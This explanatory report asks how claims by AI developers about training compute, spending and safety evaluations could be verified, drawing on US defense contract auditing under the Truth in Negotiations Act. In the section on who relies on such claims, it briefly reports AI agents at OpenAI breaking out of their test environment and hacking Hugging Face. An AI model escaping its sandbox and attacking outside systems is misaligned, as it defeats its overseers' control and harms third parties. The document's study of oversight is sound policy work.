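# Verifying AI Developers' Claims About Compute, Cost and Safety Tests: Lessons from Defense Contract Auditing

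## What do AI developers claim about themselves, and why is it hard to check?

Companies that build advanced AI models publish statements about how much computation went into a model, how much money they spent, and how the model did on tests of skill and safety. Governments have begun to base legal duties on some of these numbers, and customers and investors act on others, but few people outside the companies can confirm any of them. A self-reported claim is a statement that a company makes about itself and that others cannot confirm from public information.

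The US Department of Defense has faced a similar difficulty since the 1950s. It buys many of its weapons from a sole source, the only firm able to supply them, and only that firm knows what the work costs. According to an article in Lawfare, Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 after it came to light that contractors had overcharged. The act requires contractors in many negotiated deals to disclose their cost data and certify it as "accurate, complete, and current". Auditors have tested those certificates ever since, so there is a long record of how well such rules work and where they fail.

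### Compute, cost and test results

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform while training a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. People often confuse FLOP, which is a count, with FLOP per second, which is a speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that peak, 25,000 of these chips would need nearly four months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

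Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because they can set a threshold for it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe two: 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule the US has since dropped. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a modest role for these thresholds. It argues that crossing one should trigger a notice to the regulator and a closer review of the model, and that the choice of safeguards should depend on that review.

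On December 4, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan claimed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news bad for any international agreement that relies on checking compute. Some outsiders had guessed higher than Kaplan's figure. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, had earlier put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov now halved the estimated number of chips after revising guesses about the number format, chip efficiency and the amount of training text.

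Claims about cost cover either a single model or the whole company's spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the company spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A reader cannot work out the cost of any one model from such a total, because a developer's chips also run experiments and answer customers' queries, and only the company's own books can show how the spending is divided.

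An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Some evaluations measure useful skills, such as programming, and others look for dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers base broader judgements on the results, and these judgements are also claims. For example, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting it requires AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation of the research as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors, in the registration papers for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR,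 an outside evaluator that had studied the question inside Anthropic, but was not on that project and read only the public version of its findings. Most of the evidence that might settle the disagreement is inside the company.

### Who relies on the claims

Regulators rely on AI developers' claims about themselves, partly by design. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the job of verifying what the companies report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that the law takes this approach because companies have much of the expertise. An incident must also meet a legal threshold before a company has to report it. When AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the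 incident did not meet that threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Buyers also rely on these claims, and the US government is a large buyer. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) reports that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of adverse selection when buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. A careless developer can make the same claims without paying for safety work and charge less, so the market rewards it. Investors and insurers are in much the same position, and some insurers have responded by refusing to cover harms from AI at all.

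Rival AI companies may come to depend on each other's figures more than anyone else does. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI companies each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. A company would stop at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behavior well enough to go on. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, and remarked that companies rarely share data of this kind. Under such a scheme, each company would have to trust measurements that only its rivals could take, and a company that held back would lose ground to any competitor that reported a convenient number and carried on.

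### Private information and the direction of temptation

Economists call information private when one side of a transaction knows it and the other does not. The gap does little damage unless the informed side gains from reporting one answer over another.

Suppose a contractor expects to spend $80 million on a batch of missiles, but tells the Pentagon it will spend $100 million and negotiates a 10 percent profit on top. The Pentagon pays $110 million instead of the $88 million it would have paid with an honest estimate. If other firms could build the missile, the Pentagon could compare their offers and wouldn't need to know the contractor's costs. According to Lawfare, without that competition it has few tools for judging whether a price is reasonable.

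An auditor of that contract at least knows to look for overstated costs, because the contractor gains from them. AI developers are tempted to overstate or understate, depending on the figure and who will read it.

| Figure | Main readers | Tempting error | What the reporter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's expected cost | Pentagon | Too high | A higher price |
| Training compute | Regulators | Too low | Fewer legal duties |
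| Cost of a model | Investors, rivals, the press | Too low | A reputation for efficiency |
| Score on a useful skill | Buyers, investors | Too high | Sales and funding |
| Dangerous ability | Regulators, the public | Too low | Release on schedule |

These are tendencies, and a developer may sometimes have the opposite incentive. A company raising money might want to seem to have more compute than it does, or might play up the dangers of a model to advertise its power.

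The last two rows of the table can also describe the same test. For example, security firms want a model that is good at finding software flaws, but regulators may see that skill as a danger, so a developer has reason to report more of it to customers than to regulators. An auditor can get some help from comparing the developer's sales material with its regulatory filing.

Reporting a low compute figure can benefit a developer in two ways, by keeping a model under a threshold and by making its engineers look good. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models is false, and the company volunteered it. But readers have only the statement to go on, so they couldn't tell if it were false.

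Developers can usually give a misleading figure without lying. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the first stage of training took 90 to 99 percent of the compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for later stages and for generating artificial training data, and regulators' counting rules often leave that work out. A developer can therefore follow a rule exactly and arrive at a total well below what it used.

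Test scores have a similar weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that modest limits on how much computing an AI agent may do during a test lead evaluators to underestimate its skill at cyber tasks. A developer that wanted a low score on a hacking test could set a tight limit and accurately report the result, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely covers the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They also describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early so that it can launch on time.

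### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Developers keep outsiders away from the evidence because they fear that competitors will learn the methods behind their lead, as Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification*. Most evaluators therefore get only "black box" access, which lets them put questions to a model and read its answers but not inspect its training data or inner workings. Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train a model to pass them, and a test of knowledge about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

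Deeper access helps the evaluator more than it helps the public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a good deal of non-public material on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. That is a real improvement on the company's word alone, but readers still cannot retrace the reasoning and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

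Unlike a contractor, which knows what it paid for steel, an AI developer may not know what its model can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers find many properties of their models hard to verify, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. A wrong statement about a model's abilities may therefore be an honest mistake, which makes it harder to decide what a developer should have to certify. Compute is easier to establish, because chips and their running time leave records that someone can count.

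A developer's account of its own tests is weak evidence by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as highly feasible, since developers could supply them within a year, but finds that they provide "very little confidence" on their own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues for new public metrics and concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would go well beyond black-box testing. This access would be voluntary, however, and Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can currently do much to influence the timing, scope and publication of such work.

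### A buyer and a regulator

The sole-source weapons purchase is a useful comparison because it isolates the problem of private information. Each AI developer is the sole source of information about how much compute it used and what its safety team found, however many competitors it has. Competition may well hold down the price of using a model, but it does not reveal this information.

The comparison fits less well for remedies. The encyclopedia article *Truth in Negotiations Act* explains that the government can seek a lower price after the fact if a contractor's certified data prove wrong. In the missile example, it would ask for $22 million back. Apart from interest and the auditors' time, repayment would leave the Pentagon about where it would have been had the contractor given an honest figure. The loss is money, the records that reveal the error also show how much was lost, and the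 repayment goes to the party that lost it.

A regulator buys nothing from the developer, so it has no price to cut. Its concern is harm to other people, for instance when criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, and money may not repair that harm. The size of the misstatement is also a poor guide to the size of the damage. Delay does more harm too. An audit three years after delivery can still recover an overpayment, but learning three years late that a developer understated a dangerous ability does little for the people the model has already harmed.

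The government also obtains access differently as a buyer than as a regulator. The Pentagon can make an audit a condition of the sale, and a firm that wants the contract accepts it. A regulator needs a law that gives it the right to inspect. When the government buys AI, it can negotiate disclosure and audit terms in the contract, as it does for missiles. Those terms give it no power over a developer that sells only to private customers or that keeps its strongest model for its own staff.

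## How does the Pentagon check a contractor's account of its own costs?

Under the Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA), the Pentagon can check a contractor's certified cost data against the company's records. If the data were wrong and the error raised the price, the company must pay back the difference, even if the mistake was honest. Congress passed the act after the Pentagon tried a weaker version through its own regulations.

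### From audits to a law

In a negotiated contract, the government and the seller bargain over the price instead of using sealed bids. Such contracts became more common during the Korean War, and in 1951 Congress gave its audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), the right to inspect the records of companies that held them. GAO's general counsel recalled in *Role of the General Accounting Office in the Enactment and Implementation* (Keller, 1968) that GAO began an intensive review of defense contracts in 1956 and sent Congress a series of critical reports starting in 1957.

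Typically, a contractor had overestimated a cost it already knew fairly well, or had left its most recent experience out of the estimate. Keller did not conclude that most contractors had deliberately misled the government, or that Pentagon negotiators were careless. The negotiators were buying complicated and unusual things from companies without competitors, and they knew less than those companies about the costs. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, complained of the contractor who "alone knows what his books show to be the cost". Canizares, in *Cost or Pricing Data Requirements*, puts the overcharges that GAO found between 1957 and 1962 at $61 million, of which the government recovered $48 million.

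Vinson was especially suspicious of incentive contracts, which let a contractor keep part of any saving below a target cost. A contractor could earn that reward by inflating the target. Pert's *The Defective Pricing Law and Implementing Regulations* reports that GAO examined 218 of these contracts, worth over $8.8 billion, and found that contractors had overrun the target in only two. Good management may explain some of that, but so few overruns suggest that many targets were too high.

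The Pentagon first tried to fix the problem by regulation. The Air Force introduced an early certificate in 1958, and in October 1959 the Pentagon adopted one for all the services, for deals above $100,000 without effective competition. Contractors that supplied bad data faced no price cut until the Pentagon added one in January 1961. The Pentagon then told Congress that a law was unnecessary, but officials often ignored the rule. According to Pert, GAO looked at 364 contracts signed since October 1959 and found that 121 lacked the certified data. Keller recounts that Vinson told senators a statute was needed to make sure people followed the requirement. President Kennedy signed TINA, now officially named the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Act, on September 10, 1962.

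In those years the Army, Navy and Air Force each had their own contract auditors. GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2009) reports that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered a study in May 1962 of whether to manage this work centrally, and that the department founded the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) on June 8, 1965. By fiscal year 2008 DCAA had about 3,600 auditors and covered about 10,000 contractors. Some of the auditors worked in permanent offices at the larger contractors' plants. DCAA advises the contracting officer, who negotiates and manages the contract for the government and makes the decision on price.

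### When a contractor must disclose

The duty to disclose applies to negotiated contracts above a certain price for which the government expects only one bid. Congress set the threshold at $100,000 in *Public Law 87-653* (1962). It is now $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to the statute as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Required cost or pricing data and certification* (2026). Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that older contracts keep a $2.5 million threshold, so the two will coexist for years. Below the threshold, a contracting officer must still judge whether a price is fair and may ask for data to do so, but the contractor doesn't have to certify the data. Some contracts above the threshold are also exempt, such as those where rival bids or a commercial market have set the price.

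Subcontractors have the same duty if their own contract is large enough and every company above them in the chain has it too. Subcontracts often make up more than half of a contract's cost, according to GAO's *Defense Contract Pricing* (1992). A subcontractor submits its data to the prime contractor, the company that deals directly with the government. Pert writes that companies resented this in the early 1960s, because they guarded their costs as trade secrets and some had to show them to a prime contractor that was also a competitor. By 1964 most of the industry accepted that any cost data it gave the government had to be true, but it still resisted the government's growing demands for such data.

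The detailed procedures are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, and its Pentagon supplement, DFARS. According to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, the Pentagon has applied overhauled versions of both since February 1, 2026, so some wording and paragraph numbers may differ from the older codified text. The main duties and remedies come from the statute itself.

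### Facts and judgments

The contractor must disclose "cost or pricing data", which the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines as all facts that "a prudent buyer or seller would reasonably expect to affect price negotiations significantly". The definition excludes judgments but includes the facts they are based on.

Suppose a contractor forecasts that each missile in the next batch will take 50 hours of labor, perhaps because its best workers are about to retire. The contractor is free to make that judgment, but it must also disclose relevant facts, such as a decision it has already made to buy a component instead of building it, or timesheets showing that each missile in the last batch took 40 hours. The government's negotiators can then ask why the next batch should take longer. Canizares gives other examples of such facts, including suppliers' quotes, one-time costs and the data behind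 business projections.

In 1967 the industry wanted to limit this duty to data that a contractor had used in preparing its price, or should have used under normal business practice. The Pentagon instead extended it to any data that prudent buyers and sellers would expect to matter. Keller supported a broad reading and gave the example of a contractor that has two quotes and expects to accept the higher one. Keller would not blame the contractor for basing its estimate on the higher quote, but thought it should probably show the government both, because it might end up using the cheaper supplier, as had just happened in a case involving a company called Sparton. Under the industry's proposal, a contractor could have left out the lower quote by arguing that it had played no part in the estimate.

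The contractor must also point out the relevant facts. In the 1960s a board that hears contract disputes seemed to rule that a contractor had submitted its data if government auditors could have found them in its files. Keller asked whether a company could "turn over 20 file cabinets" and call that a submission. New rules in 1967 disallowed this. The current regulation requires a contractor either to hand over the data or to identify them specifically (Neenan 2023, *Department of Defense Contract Pricing*). Without that requirement, a company could bury a low quote among thousands of other documents and claim to have disclosed it.

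### The certificate and its date

Once the two sides agree on a price, someone at the company signs a certificate declaring that, to the best of their "knowledge and belief", the data are accurate, complete and current as of a particular date. The full wording is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certificate of Current Cost or Pricing Data*.

The three tests catch different faults. A contractor that copies a supplier's quote wrongly has submitted inaccurate data. If it reports a real quote of $1,000 but leaves out another for $900, every figure it gave is true, but the data are incomplete. If the $900 quote arrives after the contractor submits its proposal but before the two sides agree on a price, the data were complete when submitted but are no longer current, and the contractor has to update them.

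The cutoff date is normally the day the parties agree on the price. They can choose an earlier date, as close to the agreement as practicable. They can also set separate cutoff dates for particular kinds of data, because a company may know a supplier's latest price today but calculate its overhead only at the end of the month. If a contractor submits more data after the price is agreed, known as "sweep" data, the contracting officer asks for a new certificate that includes them. The Pentagon's procedural guidance, DFARS PGI, advises officers to refer contractors that persistently do this to DCAA, which takes it into account when reviewing how the company makes its estimates.

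Under the regulation, the words "knowledge and belief" do not protect a company from a price cut if the cheaper quote was reasonably available within the company, even if its negotiators had never heard of it. Otherwise, a company could profit by keeping its negotiators uninformed. A contractor that was required to certify its data but didn't is still liable if the data were defective.

The certificate covers only the data, not the accuracy of the contractor's forecasts. Under the regulation, officials cannot treat it as a substitute for analyzing the proposal.

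### Access to the records

DCAA can examine a contractor's records before the government agrees to a price, to test whether the data support the proposal. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Defective certified cost or pricing data* (2026), a contracting officer who learns at this stage that some of the data are wrong must tell the contractor at once, even when the error makes the price too low. The officer also writes a memorandum on how the two sides reached the price, which becomes important evidence later because it can show which data the government relied on.

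The Pentagon's right to recheck a contractor's figures after the award was narrower at first. Pert explains that the 1962 audit clause for ordinary fixed-price contracts let the contracting officer check the data the contractor had submitted, but not the actual cost of the work. GAO had wider access under the 1951 law and pressed the Pentagon to get its own auditors the same access, which the Pentagon agreed to do in 1967. Actual costs are useful because they can lead an auditor to a fact the contractor left out. If a company charged the government $1,000 for a part and paid $900, the auditor can ask when the company first knew about the lower price.

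Contractors worried that the Pentagon would use this access to take back any profit it thought too high. Keller cites a September 1967 memorandum from Paul Nitze, then deputy defense secretary, that limited the new audits to looking for defective data. Today's regulation has the same limit, and a contracting officer may not change the price merely because the contractor earned more than it had forecast.

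"Defective pricing" means that a contract price is too high because the certified data were inaccurate, incomplete or out of date. According to Neenan, DCAA starts a defective pricing audit by assessing which parts of the contract carry the most risk. The auditors then compare what the contractor disclosed with what it could have disclosed, and may recommend a price cut. The contracting officer should hear the contractor's side before deciding, and the dispute can then go to a board of contract appeals or a court.

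The government has to prove five things, as the National Law Review sets out:

- The missing or faulty information was cost or pricing data.
- Better data were reasonably available to the contractor by the relevant date.
- The contractor did not disclose them.
- The government relied on the defective data.
- This reliance raised the price.

The last two would be hard to prove years later because nobody can rerun the negotiation. The boards and courts therefore presume that the government relied on the data and that each dollar of error added a dollar to the price. The contractor can try to rebut this, for instance by showing that the government's negotiators never looked at the figures or that they worked from their own independent estimate.

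### What the contractor pays back

Suppose that in October 2026 a contractor negotiates a $20 million sole-source contract, and that the price includes 1,000 parts which it will buy from a supplier. The contractor prices the parts at $1,000 each, based on a quote that it shows to the government. It also has a quote for $900 from another reliable supplier, which it does not disclose. It adds 10 percent profit. Leaving out overhead to keep the sums simple, the government pays:

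1,000 × $1,000 × 1.10 = $1,100,000

With the lower quote on the table, it would have paid:

1,000 × $900 × 1.10 = $990,000

The price is $110,000 too high, made up of $100,000 in excess cost and the $10,000 profit the contractor added to it. The government can recover both through a price reduction.

The contractor also owes interest from the day the government paid for the parts until the contractor repays the money. The terms are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Price Reduction for Defective Certified Cost or Pricing Data* (2011), a clause included in the contract. The Treasury sets the rate, which can change every quarter, and the interest compounds daily. If the rate stayed at 7 percent and the contractor repaid after three years, the interest would be about $25,700.

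If the contractor knew its data were defective when it submitted them, it owes a penalty equal to the overpayment, another $110,000.

| | Honest mistake | Knowing submission |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Interest, three years at 7 percent | $25,700 | $25,700 |
| Penalty | None | $110,000 |
| Total | $135,700 | $245,700 |

These figures assume that the government has already accepted and paid for the parts. If an auditor found the $900 quote before any payment, the government would lower the price by $110,000. There would be no overpayment, so the contractor would owe no interest or penalty under this law.

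The contractor might be able to reduce the repayment. The National Law Review describes a case in which a board found the contractor not liable because the supplier had withdrawn its low price before the contractor could have used it. In another, the cheaper supplies would have needed extra work by the contractor, and the board split the difference between the two prices. Splitting the difference here would cut the excess cost to $50 a part and the repayment to $55,000.

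A contractor can also reduce the government's claim by showing that other mistakes lowered the price. Suppose it had accidentally left out records showing $40,000 of additional labor costs. With 10 percent profit, those costs would have added $44,000 to the price, so the contractor could offset that amount and repay $66,000. It would have to certify that it was entitled to the offset and prove that the records existed before the price date. It could not claim an offset for costs that it had knowingly understated, or for a forecast that turned out too low. Offsets can reduce the government's claim to zero, but they can't raise the contract price.

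Offsets were controversial in the 1960s. One board refused to allow any, and Keller argued that unlimited offsets would invite carelessly prepared proposals. Keller preferred to allow them only within the same type of cost, such as labor against labor, but admitted that the line was somewhat arbitrary. The current rules let a contractor offset a labor error against a materials error if both affected the same pricing decision.

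### Honest mistakes and knowing ones

The government can get the price reduction and the interest without proving intent, but to get the penalty it must prove that the contractor knowingly submitted defective data. Both rules are in the defective-data provisions of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code. The 1962 act provided only for the price reduction, and Congress added the interest and the penalty later.

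A contractor that overlooked the $900 quote and one that hid it have both failed to comply with TINA, but only the one that hid it can owe a penalty, because the penalty applies only to knowing submissions. A knowing falsehood can also bring triple damages under a separate law, the False Claims Act. Summaries of TINA can blur the distinction. Neenan, for example, writes at one point that the law includes penalties for contractors that do not comply with it, and quotes the knowledge condition only later.

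Critics thought it harsh to make companies pay for honest mistakes. In August 1963 Edward Hébert, the congressman who had sponsored TINA, introduced a bill to limit the price reduction to cases in which the contractor knew that its data were defective. The House committee never held a hearing on it. Keller argued for leaving the law alone because fraud statutes already covered dishonest contractors, so a law that excused honest mistakes would have added little. Following the legal scholar Samuel Williston, he also thought that when a false statement leads a buyer to pay too much, the party that made the statement should bear the loss, even if it made the statement innocently.

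This argument is convincing for a price reduction, which takes back only money the contractor would not have received if it had disclosed the facts. It would be weaker for the penalty, which goes beyond the government's loss. Under the rule, the government also doesn't have to find out what a particular employee knew several years earlier. An auditor needs to find the undisclosed quote and its date, but not whether someone deliberately hid it.

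A prime contractor can lose money over another company's error. In one of Keller's examples, a supplier's faulty data put the cost of a component at $10,000 when the correct figure is $9,000. The prime contractor doesn't notice the error and pays the supplier $10,000. The government still cuts the prime contractor's price by $1,000 for each component, and the contractor has to recover the money from the supplier. This gives prime contractors a good reason to check their suppliers' figures.

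Congress also ruled out several defenses. Most importantly, a sole supplier cannot argue that its faulty data did no harm because the Pentagon had nowhere else to go and would have paid the same price anyway. If that defense worked, the law would fail in the cases Congress wrote it for. Nor can a contractor argue that the contracting officer should have spotted the error, or that the two sides had agreed only on a total and not on the cost of each item. Under DFARS, a contractor that voluntarily reports its own defective pricing still has to return the overpayment with interest.

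### Why the law requires facts and not a fair price

An auditor can check a company's records to see whether it had a $900 quote on a certain day. If Congress had required contractors to certify that their prices were fair, the rule would have been much harder to enforce, because people can disagree about a fair price even when they have all the same information. An auditor who thought a price was too high could offer only a competing opinion.

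A promise of fairness would also shift the risks of a fixed-price contract. The contractor bears the loss if the work costs more than expected, and in return it keeps the gain if the work costs less. If the government took back the gain whenever a forecast proved too high, contractors would have little reason to find cheaper ways of working. Keller said that GAO welcomed higher profits if they came from efficiency. TINA was meant to let both sides see the facts before they bargained, and then to hold them to what they agreed.

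Under this approach, a contractor can disclose every fact and still charge too much. In the missile example from the previous section, a company expected to spend $80 million and told the Pentagon $100 million. To recover the money, the government would need to find facts that the company had left out, such as a supplier's quote or the hours spent on an earlier batch. Showing that the forecast was bad would not be enough. A sole supplier can also disclose all its costs and then insist on a large profit, and TINA gives the government no power to make it accept less.

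Another weakness is that the certificate covers only facts that existed when the two sides agreed on a price. GAO's 1992 report describes a contractor that used competing bids for 66 subcontracts to set its price with the Pentagon, then asked for new bids after the deal was done. It saved $10.4 million on 55 of the subcontracts and paid about $1.5 million more on 10 others, for a net saving of $8.9 million. GAO thought the practice was widespread. The contractor could not have disclosed the new bids before the deal, so its certificate could be true even though the Pentagon overpaid.

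## How much false or incomplete cost data did the audits find?

Between fiscal years 1987 and 1991, DCAA found defective pricing in more than one of every three contracts it audited, and put the total at $3.67 billion. GAO published a series of reports on these audits in 1992. It had recently named defense contract pricing as one of 17 federal program areas especially vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement. GAO's *Status of Defective Pricing* gives the counts:

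| | Audits | Audits that found defective pricing | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contracts | 8,566 | 3,048 | 36 percent | $2.31 billion |
| Subcontracts | 2,795 | 1,053 | 38 percent | $1.36 billion |
| Total | 11,361 | 4,101 | 36 percent | $3.67 billion |

Defective pricing came to about 0.8 percent of the $443 billion total value of the audited contracts. Faulty data were common but usually changed the price only slightly. When an audit found a problem, the defective pricing averaged about $900,000, while the average audited contract was worth about $39 million.

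A buyer that wants its money back cares mostly about the 0.8 percent, but the one in three matters more to an AI regulator, which worries about harm rather than overpayment.

The yearly totals don't reliably show whether contractors were becoming more honest. Reported defective pricing rose from $574.5 million in 1987 to $896.6 million in 1990, then fell to $731 million in 1991. GAO attributed the 1990 peak partly to DCAA clearing a backlog and returning to contracts it had already audited.

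### A small group of contractors

About 6 percent of the audited contractors accounted for about 80 percent of the defective pricing. For fiscal years 1990 and 1991 alone, GAO's *Contract Pricing* (1992) found that about 7 percent accounted for 86 percent.

Some of this concentration would appear even if every contractor were equally careful. If two companies each overstate their costs by 1 percent, and one sells the Pentagon $2 billion of equipment while the other sells $20 million, the larger company will account for 99 percent of the total overstatement. To show that the 6 percent were worse than their peers, an analyst would have to compare their share of the defective pricing with their share of the contract value. DCAA also considered a contractor's history when it chose what to audit, so a company with past problems was likely to face more audits, which could then find more problems.

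In September testimony, GAO (1988) described a contractor that had failed to disclose relevant pricing data on 84 of 144 material items, which raised the price of two contracts by $8.4 million. Because more than half the items were affected, an isolated oversight is unlikely. The company may have hidden the data, or it may have lacked a reliable way to get suppliers' latest quotes to the people who prepared its proposals. The Pentagon could not recover another $5.4 million because the contractor had obtained lower quotes after the negotiations ended.

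GAO blamed much of the overpricing on weak estimating systems, the procedures a company uses to turn its records into a proposed price. The Pentagon has required major contractors to have sound estimating systems since March 1988. In 1991 GAO found that many known faults in these systems had gone uncorrected for long periods, and that some contracting officers treated a fault as fixed once the contractor promised to fix it.

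The Pentagon's database for tracking these faults was also unreliable. GAO's *Contract Pricing* (May 1992) checked the entries for 49 high-risk contractors and found 35 of them inaccurate or incomplete. Five entries wrongly listed a contractor's faults as corrected.

### The subcontracts DCAA did not know about

Subcontracts made up 16 percent of the dollars DCAA examined but 37 percent of the defective pricing it found. Defective pricing per dollar examined was therefore about three times as high for subcontracts as for prime contracts. In fiscal year 1991, subcontracts accounted for $484 million, or 66 percent, of the defective pricing.

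Defective pricing made up a larger share of the value of small subcontracts. In its May report, GAO put the average at 2.9 percent for subcontracts of $100 million or more and 11.2 percent for those under $10 million. Both averages are higher than the 1.9 percent implied by the five-year totals for all audited subcontracts, so they probably cover only the subcontracts in which auditors found defective pricing.

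One likely reason is that the Pentagon left much of the checking to the prime contractor, which had little to gain from doing it early. According to GAO, prime contractors too often waited to examine their suppliers' proposals closely until they had settled their own price with the Pentagon. GAO looked at 12 subcontracts awarded without competition, each estimated at more than $1 million. The prime contractors paid about $8.8 million less for them in total than the Pentagon had agreed to. Some of that difference may have come from hard bargaining after the deal, which TINA does not forbid.

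DCAA could not make up for this, because it did not know that most of the subcontracts existed. In a GAO sample of 211 negotiated subcontracts worth about $337 million, DCAA was unaware of 186, or 88 percent. Those 186 were worth about $189 million, an average of $1 million each, while the 25 that DCAA knew about averaged almost $6 million. DCAA therefore tended to miss smaller subcontracts, where defective pricing made up the largest share of the price.

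The main cause was that no rule required prime contractors to give DCAA a list of their subcontracts. The DCAA office auditing a prime contractor might also find a subcontract and not tell the DCAA office responsible for the supplier. GAO recommended that the offices share this information, and that the Pentagon study the costs and benefits of making prime contractors report every subcontract covered by TINA. By December 1992 the Pentagon was acting on both recommendations.

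DCAA could not sample subcontracts it did not know existed, so it would have learned nothing about the other 186 by auditing more of the 25 it knew about. Not knowing about them also distorted its budget, since an agency that is unaware of most of its potential work will ask for too few auditors.

A regulator of AI developers would face the same difficulty with training runs and safety tests. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills 20 times and accurately reports only the 12 most reassuring results. An auditor who checks those 12 will find no errors. Auditors need a list of all 20 tests and of all large training runs, including those for models that only the developer's staff use. A law could require developers to log each test before running it. The log would also be self-reported, but an auditor who found records of an unlogged test would have clear evidence of a violation.

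### What the audit figures can show

The one-in-three finding applies to the contracts that DCAA audited, which were not a random sample. According to GAO's *High Risk Contractors*, DCAA assessed each year how much risk the major contractors posed and selected contracts accordingly. For fiscal year 1992, it planned to audit one in 15 high-risk and one in 30 medium-high-risk fixed-price contracts worth less than $10 million. In earlier years it had been unable to complete all its planned audits.

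This is a sensible way to recover money, but it can greatly exaggerate how common the problem is. Imagine 1,000 contracts, of which 100 are high-risk and 900 low-risk. Forty percent of the high-risk contracts are defectively priced, and 10 percent of the low-risk ones, so the true rate is 13 percent:

(40 + 90) / 1,000 = 13 percent

Now suppose the auditors examine 60 high-risk contracts and 30 low-risk ones. They should find about 24 defective contracts in the first group and three in the second:

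(24 + 3) / 90 = 30 percent

The auditors' figure is more than double the true one, even though they made no mistakes. They could correct it by weighting each group by its size, but only if they had chosen contracts at random within each group and knew how many contracts each group contained. DCAA did not have those totals for subcontracts. An AI regulator could avoid much of this error by auditing some randomly chosen claims as well as the ones it suspects.

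Auditors were also sometimes wrong. GAO (1993) found that contracting officers dismissed audit findings because of errors, inconclusive evidence or signs that the government's negotiators had not relied on the faulty data. In fiscal year 1992, the officers upheld about 40 percent of the money auditors questioned in the cases they settled. Officers often accepted less to avoid a court fight, so the rest was not all auditor error. In the paperwork for 67 audits, GAO found some support for the officers' doubts and some reasons to question the officers' own decisions. The $3.67 billion is therefore the amount auditors alleged, and nobody established how much of it was a true overcharge.

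Other errors would make the reported rate too low. Auditors presumably missed some undisclosed data, particularly where a company kept poor records, and the published figures are not enough to estimate how often this happened.

### What DCAA finds today

DCAA's recent annual totals are much larger than $3.67 billion, but they cover many kinds of audit. The figures for fiscal year 2024 come from DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025). For 2025, DCAA's *Management Discussion and Analysis* gives most of the same measures, and Reynolds's *DCAA Annual Report to Congress* summarizes the annual report the agency released in April 2026.

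| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 2,465 | 2,480 |
| Costs examined | $599.8 billion | $788.4 billion |
| Costs and estimates auditors disputed | $15.9 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Savings DCAA claimed | $5.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

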